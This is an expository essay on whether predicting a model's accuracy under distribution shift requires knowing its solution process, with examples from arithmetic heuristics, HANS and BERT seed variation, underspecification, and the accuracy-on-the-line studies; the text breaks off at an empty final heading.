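# Whether knowing a model's solution process is needed to predict performance under distribution shift

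## What is in dispute, and what does it mean to predict performance under a shift?

A machine-learning model is tested on one set of inputs and then used on others. When the two sets differ systematically, researchers call the difference a distribution shift, and the model's accuracy often changes, sometimes slightly and sometimes drastically. Researchers disagree about what one must know to predict that change. Some think one must know the model's solution process, the steps by which it gets from an input to its answer. Others think a wide enough record of its right and wrong answers is sufficient.

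### Two ways to add

Suppose two models add three-digit numbers. The first, the carrying model, works from right to left and carries a 1 to the next column whenever a column comes to ten or more. This is an algorithm, a procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task. The second, the matching model, writes its answer from left to right. It adds 1 to a column based only on whether the pair of digits immediately to the right is one of those that sum to ten or more. This is a heuristic, a rule that is right on some inputs and wrong on others.

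Both models give 438 for 147 + 291. The carrying model gives 403 for 147 + 256, but the matching model gives 303, because the tens digits sum to 9 and the matching rule ignores the carry from the units. Both models score 100% on a test that contains no sums of this kind.

The matching model becomes less accurate as the numbers get longer. It fails whenever a column that sums to exactly 9 is directly left of a column that sums to ten or more. With random digits, the chance of this for any two adjacent columns is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, and the model's accuracy on n-digit sums is a(n) = a(n−1) − 0.045 × a(n−2), with a(0) = a(1) = 1. This gives 91% for three digits and about 40% for twenty, while the carrying model stays at 100% at every length.

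Both models are simplified, but both have real counterparts. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that implements carrying. In another training run, the parts of the carrying algorithm were in place around epoch 500, but the model then lost them as it specialised in three-digit sums. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that three large language models add with a one-digit lookahead much like the matching rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes the arithmetic of Llama3-8B, a language model, as a "bag of heuristics", in which many internal units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an even first operand.

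Whether the matching model can add depends on how one defines the capability. Under a process-defined construct, a model has a capability only if it reaches its answers in a specified way, so the matching model cannot add, whatever its score. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) defends such a construct for intelligence in general, which it locates in the process of attempting, failing and revising. It calls two systems weakly equivalent if their outputs are the same, and strongly equivalent if their processes match on seven features that can be measured in people and machines.

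Under an outcome-defined construct, a model has a capability if it gives correct answers over a specified range of inputs, however it reaches them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, observe that nearly all current AI evaluations define capability this way, since they equate it with average performance over a distribution of questions. On this definition, the matching model can add over the range of the easy test but not over twenty-digit sums, so the evaluator has to specify the range.

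### Source, target and the kinds of shift

Write P for the source distribution, the inputs on which someone has already tested the model, together with their right answers. Write Q for the target distribution, the inputs for which someone wants a prediction. The model's expected error on the target is

R_Q(f) = E_{(x,y)~Q} [ ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the right answer, and ℓ measures the discrepancy. A test on P estimates the same quantity with P in place of Q. How far the estimate carries over depends partly on how Q differs from P, and there are four common ways.

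The target may be a new mix of familiar inputs. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers sorted addition problems by their carry structure and tested three model checkpoints on each sort. On problems where a carry runs through every digit, accuracy was 96.8–100%. On problems whose digits merely suggest a long chain of carries, it was 65.6–73.8%. A model with 98% on the one sort and 70% on the other would score 95.2% on a test with nine long chains in every ten problems, and 72.8% if the proportions were reversed. Nobody needs the solution process for this calculation. It takes the accuracy on each sort and the new proportions, and it holds as long as accuracy within each sort stays put. (Anyone who had reasoned that more carrying means more errors would have put the two sorts in the wrong order.)

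A shift can also change the surface form of the problems but not the problems themselves. The same researchers put a vertical bar between adjacent digits of the operands, which doesn't change any of the correct answers. They tested the two formats on different equations, so part of any difference they found is sampling noise.

Performance is harder to predict when the shift is to a new region of inputs, because the source contains nothing like them and so provides no accuracy to reweight. The usual example is a shift to longer sums. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) analyzes failures on 20-digit sums. Almost all occurred on additions with at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive, and the wrong answers were usually off in only a few digits, mostly the leading ones.

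Finally, the relation between input and right answer may change. If the people asking "17 + 25" switch from base ten to base eight without saying so, the right answer goes from 42 to 44. The carrying model will fail on it, as will any other model that has learned base ten perfectly, because an algorithm protects only against shifts within its task.

### The two arguments

The argument for process-defined constructs runs as follows.

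1. Two models can earn the same score on the source distribution by different solution processes, so the score does not settle which process a model has.
2. Different solution processes give different answers on some inputs outside the source distribution.
3. Performance on the target distribution therefore depends on something that the source score leaves open.
4. So predicting performance on the target requires knowledge of the process, and a capability should be defined by the process.

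Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise that outcome metrics establish task success but do not by themselves establish the reasoning behind it. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) states this as a general limit on such metrics. Jo and Wilson express it with a formula from psychometrics, the theory of mental testing. A test-taker who has the skills an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. One who lacks them answers correctly with probability g, by a guess or a shortcut. If s is 0.09 and g is 0.91, both have the same expected score, 0.91.

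The second premise is true of the two adding models, but experiments are needed to find out how often it holds for real models with equal scores. It also implies only that the processes diverge on *some* inputs, which may never appear in the target distribution.

The dispute is over the step from 3 to 4. The time a kettle takes to boil depends on its heating element, but anyone who has boiled it a few times can predict that time without knowing what the element is made of.

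The counter-argument starts from there.

1. A score on one distribution leaves the process open, but an evaluator can test on many distributions.
2. If two processes differ in a way that matters on the target, then there are inputs on which they give different answers, and a varied enough set of tests will include inputs of that kind.
3. Performance across such a set therefore predicts performance on the target, whatever the process.
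4. So prediction requires no look at the process, and a capability can be defined by correct answers over a specified range of inputs.

The adding models give this some support. Tests of the matching model on sums of three, four, five and six digits would show accuracies near 91.0, 86.7, 82.6 and 78.7%, each about 0.953 times the one before. A forecaster who knows nothing about carries could extend the series to twenty digits and correctly predict 40%. The second premise is the weak point, because "varied enough" has no independent definition and the target may be a region that no test covers.

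A trend across tests can also break if the model changes its process partway through. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a formula for accuracy as a function of length. The formula fitted two language models, Flash and DeepSeek, on ordinary addition but failed completely for a third, Gemini Pro. The researchers suspected that Gemini Pro uses different algorithms at different lengths. They then wrote a prompt that forces a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, and all three models followed the curve. This suggests that a changing process caused the failure, but the new prompt also made the models write out intermediate steps, which could have made the errors more regular for other reasons. The researchers could tell from the answers alone that the formula did not fit, but they needed a guess about the process to explain why.

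Kalaitzidis (2026), who defends the process side, argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a system with the claimed mechanism and one that only approximates its behaviour can be indistinguishable under a benchmark's conditions and diverge only outside them. He would reject his own framework if standard benchmarks predicted the relevant behaviour in genuinely novel conditions at least as well as criteria built around the mechanism. This is a fair test, and it treats the dispute as empirical. Even if process-defined constructs predicted no better, someone might still want them for other reasons, such as explaining behaviour.

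### Where validity theory places the question

Researchers in educational testing faced the same problem long before machine learning researchers did. Validity theory, the study of what one may conclude from a test score, divides the reasoning into steps. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, distinguishes between generalization and extrapolation. Generalization is inference from the questions asked to other questions of the same sort. Extrapolation is inference from the test to behaviour that differs from it in potentially important ways. His running example is an algebra test that places college students in either calculus or a remedial course. The conclusion that a student who passes will manage the algebra in a calculus course is an extrapolation.

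Kane says such an extrapolation rests on an assumed relationship between the two kinds of behaviour, such as "similarity or overlap in processes used". This example seems to support the process side, but he also allows extrapolation based on fairly loose notions of similarity and draws no sharp line between extrapolation and generalization.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's scheme to machine-learning benchmarks. Their conditions for extrapolation are that performance is robust across related learning problems and distributions, and that scores on one metric are informative about others. None of these conditions concerns the model's solution process. They are presented as sufficient rather than necessary, however, so an argument from process could in principle also justify extrapolation. Predicting performance under a distribution shift is extrapolation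 in Kane's sense, and the two camps disagree about what can justify it.

*Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer* (Embretson, 1996) distinguishes construct representation from nomothetic span. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to solve a test's items. Nomothetic span concerns how the test's scores relate to other measures of individual differences. Embretson holds that the span depends on the representation, and she tested this with two spatial tests that both ask people to compare folded objects with an unfolded pattern. On the conventional test, people could rule out many wrong options by matching features in words. Embretson designed the other test to prevent this. She gave the tests to separate groups drawn from 209 undergraduates, and verbal ability influenced scores substantially less on the redesigned test.

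A difference in process can affect what a score correlates with. This doesn't show that prediction requires knowing the process, since a researcher can measure the correlations without knowing it.

### What one wants to predict, and from what

"Predicting performance" can mean at least three things. A buyer choosing between two models needs to know how they will rank on the target distribution. An operator deciding whether a model is good enough needs to know how accurate it will be there. Someone who plans to have people check the doubtful cases needs to know which inputs the model will get wrong.

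The three jobs differ in difficulty. A list of the inputs a model will fail on gives its performance level by counting, and the levels of several models give their ranking. But a ranking doesn't determine the levels, and a level doesn't determine which inputs fail. The forecaster who extended the series to 40% does not know which twenty-digit sums will go wrong. A ranking can also stay the same when the levels change. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on a recreated version of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, but kept the same order. Evidence that outcomes are enough to predict a ranking is therefore little evidence that they are enough to predict levels or specific failures.

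The answer also depends on what the forecaster has in hand.

| State of information | In the addition example | What one can do without the process |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled target inputs | Twenty-digit sums with their correct totals | Run the model and mark its answers |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Twenty-digit sums without the totals | Run the model and read its answers and its confidence in them, but not mark them |
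| Other distributions only | Marked sums of three to ten digits, in several formats | Look for a trend across tests and extend it |
| Source distribution only | Marked three-digit sums | Assume that the score carries over |

There is little to dispute when labelled target inputs are available, because running the model on a sample of them gives a direct estimate of its accuracy, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Models can be ranked by comparing these estimates, and the results also show which inputs in the sample each model gets wrong. Knowledge of the process can matter for prediction only where labelled target inputs are missing, expensive or too rare to sample.

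Those cases are common. Inputs are missing when the target lies in the future. Labels are hard to get when the right answer takes an expert's time or a long wait, as with a diagnosis that only later events confirm. Rare failures take many trials to measure. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a claim of fewer than one failure in a million needs about three million labeled trials. An accurate account of the process that showed where the model fails would save most of that work.

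### What counts as knowing the process

The phrase "knowing the process" covers three things that differ greatly in cost and reliability.

The easiest to obtain is a hypothesis about the steps the model follows, which can be based on outputs alone. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that a large proportion of models' addition errors were consistent with one of two slips in ordinary long addition. One is misalignment, where the digits of one operand shift sideways. The other is a close carry failure, where the model carries when a column sums to 9 or fails to carry when it sums to 10. But the matching model's wrong answer of 303 also fits the second description, since the tens column in that sum comes to 10 with the carry from the units. Either matching or long addition with a failed carry would explain the mistake, and the two lead to different predictions for longer sums.

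It takes more work to measure something inside the model that tracks its solution process without fully explaining it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B completed correctly with 50 that it got wrong. A weaker combined push from the relevant units towards the correct answer explained the failures, while the number of those units did not. This measurement currently requires the correct answer, so it explains failures after the fact. A forecaster with unlabelled inputs would need a version that doesn't require the answer.

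The most demanding kind of account is a verified one, which identifies the parts of the model that carry out each step and passes a test by intervention. For the model that carries, it would identify an internal quantity that stands for "carry 1". Switching that quantity on should raise the next digit by one. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* comes closest to such an account, in small networks. In a large language model, the researchers found a similar internal division between sums below ten and sums of ten or more, but they thought a fully interpretable implementation was unlikely.

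Researchers who diagnose human learners have found that a more detailed model of reasoning can apply to fewer situations. In *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, Yang and Embretson describe a tutoring system for the programming language LISP whose model of student reasoning was detailed enough to capture 80% of student errors. That detail also limited its diagnoses to a very limited range of situations.

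How strong the conclusion that prediction "requires knowledge of the process" is depends on what counts as knowledge. If a hypothesis about the process is enough, the requirement is mild, and someone who sees only the model's answers can often meet it. If knowledge means a verified account, the conclusion implies that nobody could predict anything about large models under a shift, and the stable ImageNet rankings count against that.

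## When do models with the same score behave differently on new inputs?

The argument for process-defined constructs assumes that different solution processes give different answers somewhere outside the source distribution. This is true by construction for the carrying and matching models, but it needs testing for trained networks. Some models with nearly equal scores are up to 66 points apart on new sentences, while some networks with quite different internals always give the same answers.

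### A limit on how far two models can diverge

Take two models, f and g, and a target distribution Q. Wherever they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so those inputs add nothing to the difference between their accuracies. Only inputs on which they disagree can do that:

acc_Q(f) − acc_Q(g) = P_Q(f right, g wrong) − P_Q(f wrong, g right).

Neither probability on the right can be larger than the chance that the two answers differ. It follows that

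|acc_Q(f) − acc_Q(g)| ≤ P_Q(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

Under the disagreement bound, the accuracy gap between two models on a target is at most the probability that their answers differ on that target. The bound can be estimated from the models' answers to unlabelled target inputs, without knowing their solution processes. If two models give different answers to 2% of those inputs, their accuracies are within 2 percentage points of each other (sampling error aside), even if nobody can tell which model is better. The bound doesn't limit the accuracies themselves, so two models that always agree could both be at 95% or both at 5%.

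The gap in accuracy reaches the bound when one model is right on every input where the two disagree. It is smaller when each model is right on some of those inputs, or when both give different wrong answers on some of them.

### Two rules for brackets

Suppose the task is to say whether a string of brackets is properly nested, meaning that all the brackets pair up, with each opening bracket before its closing one. A nesting rule reads the string from left to right and accepts it if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. A counting rule checks only that the final counts are equal. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`. They disagree on `())(`, which the counting rule accepts because it has two brackets of each kind, and the nesting rule rejects because the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the third character.

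For this task the nesting rule is an algorithm and the counting rule is a heuristic. There are 252 strings with five opening and five closing brackets, and only 42 of them are nested. The rules therefore disagree on the other 210, and they agree on every string with unequal counts. How much this matters depends on the target:

| Target distribution | Share of disputed strings | Accuracy of the counting rule | Gap to the nesting rule |
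|---|---|---|---|
| Only nested strings and strings with unequal counts | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| One string in ten drawn at random from the 252, the rest with unequal counts | 8.3% | 91.7% | 8.3 points |
| All 1,024 strings of ten brackets, equally likely | 20.5% | 79.5% | 20.5 points |
| Only the 210 disputed strings | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The two rules are the same in every row, so a forecaster who knows which rule a model follows still can't predict its accuracy without also knowing the share of disputed strings in the target. In the first row, knowing the rule doesn't help, because both rules give the same prediction.

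*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 270 networks trained on strings that fit two rules did not all behave the same way on strings where the rules conflict.

### Heuristics in language inference

The best-known case in real language data dates from 2019 and involves natural language inference, in which a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Researchers commonly trained and tested models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres, with each pair labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

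McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that a model could do well on MNLI without working out who did what to whom. They proposed three heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: the premise implies any sentence made up of its words.
- Subsequence: the premise implies any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: the premise implies any complete phrase or clause within it.

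Little in the training data discouraged these heuristics. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 examples support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could fit them by adding a crude rule about negation and keep the heuristic for everything else.

The researchers built a test called HANS to separate the heuristics from correct inference. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. In one case where a heuristic fails, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge", although both sentences use the same words.

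Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the best language models available, all scored well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right where the heuristics were right. Where the heuristics failed, accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance suggests the models were following a systematic rule rather than guessing. For one of the four, the design confirms this, because the model receives no information about word order and so cannot distinguish "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer".

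BERT's accuracy varied more. It scored 0% on swaps of subject and object but 39% on sentences with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not imply that the actor saw the doctor. A model that strictly followed the lexical overlap heuristic would have scored 0% on both.

In one respect, HANS supports the view that predicting performance under distribution shift requires knowing a model's solution process. The researchers guessed how models were solving the task and used that guess to choose which sentences to write. Collecting more sentences like those in MNLI would have turned up few that exposed the problem.

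### One hundred copies of BERT

That experiment compared four different models, so differences in design could explain the differences in their answers. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) removed this explanation by fine-tuning (further training) the same pretrained BERT on the MNLI task 100 separate times. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

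On MNLI examples held out from training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and on 72% of the examples either all 100 models were right or all 100 were wrong. By the disagreement bound, the accuracies of an average pair could have differed by up to 6.9 points on MNLI. The largest gap between any two models was 1.2 points, because when two models disagreed, each was right about as often as the other.

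On the subject-object swaps in HANS, the same 100 models scored from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. This gap is as large as the bound allows, because the model at 0% got every swap wrong and so disagreed with the best model on exactly the 66.2% that the best model got right.

The earlier study tested a single BERT, which scored 0% on these swaps. That score was partly due to the particular training run, so it may not hold for BERT in general.

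The spread was also confined to certain sentences. All 100 models scored between 0% and 4% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. One model's score on passives would have predicted the other 99 almost perfectly. Performance was reasonably consistent across five of HANS's six main categories.

The effect of this spread on overall accuracy depends on how common swaps are in the target. If swaps made up 1% of a target that otherwise resembled MNLI, and each model's accuracy on each kind of sentence stayed the same, no two of the 100 models could differ by more than 0.01 × 66.2 + 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.9 points. If swaps made up half the target, the gap could reach almost 34 points.

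It is less clear that the models had different solution processes in any strong sense. Even the best one got a third of the swaps wrong, so the models did not divide neatly into those that used correct syntax and those that used the heuristic. There is some evidence of a division in their weights, however. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an earlier finding that the models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of low error in weight space with higher error between them. Sorting the models by basin gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their answers.

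### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the source distribution. Arbitrary details then determine which model it returns, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. This differs from the more familiar failure in which models learn to rely on a misleading clue in the training data, such as a doctor's ink marks around a suspicious mole. A misleading clue should harm every model trained on the data in much the same way, whereas underspecification makes models trained in the same way behave differently on new inputs.

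D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and data from those weeks can determine only that rate. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 equally well. But at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 30% in the second. More early data would not distinguish the two cases, but knowledge of the process would, such as a medical study of how long patients stay infectious. D'Amour and colleagues note that real forecasters use such knowledge and also test their models in forecasting scenarios.

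For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both sets on ImageNet, on ImageNet pictures with severe artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which contains photos of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

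| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in scores among copies of ResNet-50 was up to 24 times as large on a corrupted test as on ImageNet, and a copy's ImageNet score did little to predict its score on the corrupted images. These differences were only a few points, though, far smaller than the 66-point gap between copies of BERT. Most of the loss under pixelation was common to all the copies of ResNet-50, so a forecaster who had tested one copy would have been roughly right about the rest.

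The disagreement bound is very loose on ObjectNet. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet images and 16% of ImageNet images, yet their accuracies on ObjectNet usually differed by less than a percentage point. A forecaster who knew one copy's accuracy could predict another's very well, but would find it much harder to predict which images the other copy would get wrong.

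### Does the spread persist in larger models?

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and larger models might be more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found some support for this when they compared the probabilities that language models trained with different seeds give to the next token, a word or piece of a word. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. But models with similar predictions on most text can still differ on the sentences in a particular target.

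*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with eight seeds. Their benchmark accuracy varied strongly, even when only the initial weights changed and the order of the data stayed fixed. But accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, was relatively stable, and so was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. As with BERT, models with similar scores on the training task had different scores elsewhere.

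By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found a spread of only 1.6 points on a grammar test across three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Three runs can easily miss an outlier, but a 66-point range seems unlikely in that setting.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) comes closest to the design of the hundred BERTs. It compares models pretrained from 266 different seeds, each fine-tuned from the point in pretraining where it reached the same held-out loss, to within 0.005. The models still generalized differently. In two further experiments that crossed pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 90% and 74% of the variance. If that holds more widely, one or two trial fine-tunings of a pretrained model would reveal a good deal about how later ones will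 generalize, without looking inside it. However, the hundred BERTs generalized differently despite sharing one pretrained model, which is a reason not to rely on this too much.

Changing only the random seed in fine-tuning can also shift a model's score considerably. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the same recipe was repeated with different seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions. The researchers had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from this variation. Because the variation was measured on one fixed benchmark, it is evidence that training is unstable, but only indirect evidence that models with equal scores behave differently on new inputs.

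The spread persists in some language models several times the size of BERT, but these studies don't show whether it persists in much larger ones. How wide the spread is depends heavily on the test, as it did for BERT.

### Different algorithms with the same answers

Networks that give the same answers can also differ internally. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, in which the count returns to 0 after 58, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, tested on the rest, and kept only networks that got every test pair right.

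Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, but they use the circle in two ways. The Clock algorithm turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. For inputs a and b, the two algorithms score each candidate answer c as

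Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score does not depend on c, so it cannot change which candidate scores highest. It does shrink the margin of victory when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

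Two networks that answer all 3,481 pairs correctly never disagree, so by the disagreement bound they have equal accuracy on every target distribution over those pairs. Knowing which algorithm either network uses therefore doesn't help predict its answers on these pairs.

Damaging the networks does reveal the difference between them. Zhong and colleagues cut the internal representation of the numbers down to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. With three circles left, the Pizza network scored 91.4% and the Clock network 100%. An engineer planning to compress the networks would therefore want to know which algorithm each one uses, but compression, unlike distribution shift, changes the model and not just its inputs.

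There is a looser parallel in language models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares how well training runs of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, work out the meaning of ambiguous words. The runs improved in much the same way, but the attention heads (components that carry information between words) most important for the task were in different layers depending on the run.

Someone who thinks that different processes must give different answers could reply that Clock and Pizza are one process. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue for something like this from the networks' internals in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. On their account, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates, the network picks the candidate that the sets share, and Clock and Pizza are two ways of doing this.

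Whether two processes count as different depends on how finely we describe them. If we call them different only when their answers differ, the premise that different processes give different answers on some inputs is true by definition and doesn't help predict performance. Under any finer description, the premise is false for some pairs of algorithms, because two algorithms that are always right must always agree. It still holds for an algorithm and a heuristic, which by definition disagree on some inputs in the task. Even then, the difference matters for predicting performance only if the target distribution includes inputs on which they disagree.

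## How well does a score on one distribution predict the score on another?

Researchers wrote the subject-object swaps in HANS to make a heuristic fail. On many target distributions not designed for this purpose, a model's source score predicts its target score very closely. On others, the source score tells us almost nothing about the target score, and on a few, a higher source score goes with a lower target score.

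### Three thousand models and a straight line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, nearly all of them on image recognition, and tested them on both source and target distributions. The models ranged from modern neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a new picture by looking up the most similar stored ones. The researchers also varied the amount of training data, the length of training and the training settings. They then plotted each model's target score against its source score and fitted a straight line.

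For some of these lines, the table gives R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Source and target | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | New photos, collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | New photos, collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
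| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | Photos from another collection, same categories | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10-C Fog | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Wildlife photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Wildlife photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually scored lower on the target distribution than on the source, but the size of the drop was predictable. Training on more data or for longer changed both scores, but they still followed the same linear relationship.

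This is strong evidence for outcome sampling. Nearest neighbours and deep networks classify images in very different ways, yet on several of these shifts their scores fall on the same line. In those cases, knowing which method produced a source score would barely have improved a forecast based on that score alone. On some ImageNet targets, including ObjectNet, however, the line for standard networks fit the least accurate models less well.

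### Reading a prediction off the line

The line is straight only after a change of scale. On an ordinary percentage scale, a rising line would have to bend somewhere, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so those three accuracies are equally far apart. If Φ is the function that turns such a point back into a percentage, the line is

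Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = a × Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b.

For the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope a of 0.946 and an offset b of −0.309. If a new model scores 76% on ImageNet, the probit of its score is 0.706. Its predicted probit on ImageNet-V2 is 0.946 × 0.706 − 0.309 = 0.359, which corresponds to a score of 64.0%. A model with 86% on ImageNet would get 76.2%. A forecaster who assumed that scores carry over unchanged would be about 12 points too high for the first model and 10 points too high for the second.

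A high R² is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. The plots range from very poor models to very good ones, and a line fitted across that range can have an R² of 0.99 and still be off by about a percentage point for individual models. Miller and colleagues conjecture that models trained only on the source distribution stay within one percentage point of the line on shifts like this one. A buyer comparing models that score 76.0% and 76.5% would predict a difference of about 0.6 points on ImageNet-V2, which is within that margin.

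### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which a line has to appear. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. In the source distribution, one class clusters around a point μ and the other around −μ, with the same random scatter σ in every direction. The classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and answers according to the sign of the total. Its accuracy on the source is

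acc_P = Φ(m), where m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The quantity m measures how well the weights line up with the direction that separates the classes. Now let the distribution shift. The centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the scatter becomes γσ. On the probit scale, the accuracy on the target is

Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) × m + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero roughly as 1/√d, which leaves a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the source gets 91.9% on the target.

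Two classifiers in this setting can have quite different weights but the same m. They then score the same on the source and almost the same on the target, because the shift is unrelated to their differences. The result fails if someone who knows the weights chooses Δ to lower their target scores, and it can also fail if a model's pretraining data contains information about Δ.

The theory's setting is far simpler than real photographs, and its line passes through the origin, which the ImageNet line doesn't. But the researchers used it to predict correctly that noise would weaken the linear fit if it changed the shape of the data's scatter, and not only its size. When they added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. When they used noise whose variation across pixels matched that of the images, R² rose to 0.93. They made the prediction from the shift alone, without examining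 how any of the networks worked.

Miller and colleagues also discuss an explanation by Mania and Sra, who assume that a less accurate model is seldom right on an input that a more accurate model gets wrong. They derive from this an approximately linear relationship between accuracy on one distribution and accuracy on the other. Checking the assumption requires only the models' answers and the labels.

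### Models above the line

Once there is a line, one can ask which models beat it. Taori and colleagues had earlier introduced the term effective robustness for a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source score:

effective robustness = acc_Q − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b).

If the model with 76% on ImageNet scored 70% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness would be 6 points. A model can have no effective robustness and still have a high target score because it's better on both distributions.

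Few methods raise a model above the line that predicts its score on one distribution from its score on another. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which various techniques meant to make models robust, such as training on deliberately altered images, did no better than ordinary training on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and FMoW. Pretraining on other data sometimes helps. Two CLIP models, trained on images paired with text and not on ImageNet's own labels, were clearly above the line on all seven ImageNet targets in the study. Models often fall back to the line after fine-tuning.

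Effective robustness thus directly measures the part of performance under shift that the source score doesn't predict. In these cases, a forecaster could anticipate some of it by knowing what data the model was trained on, which is much easier to find out than how the model reaches its answers.

### Agreement in place of labels

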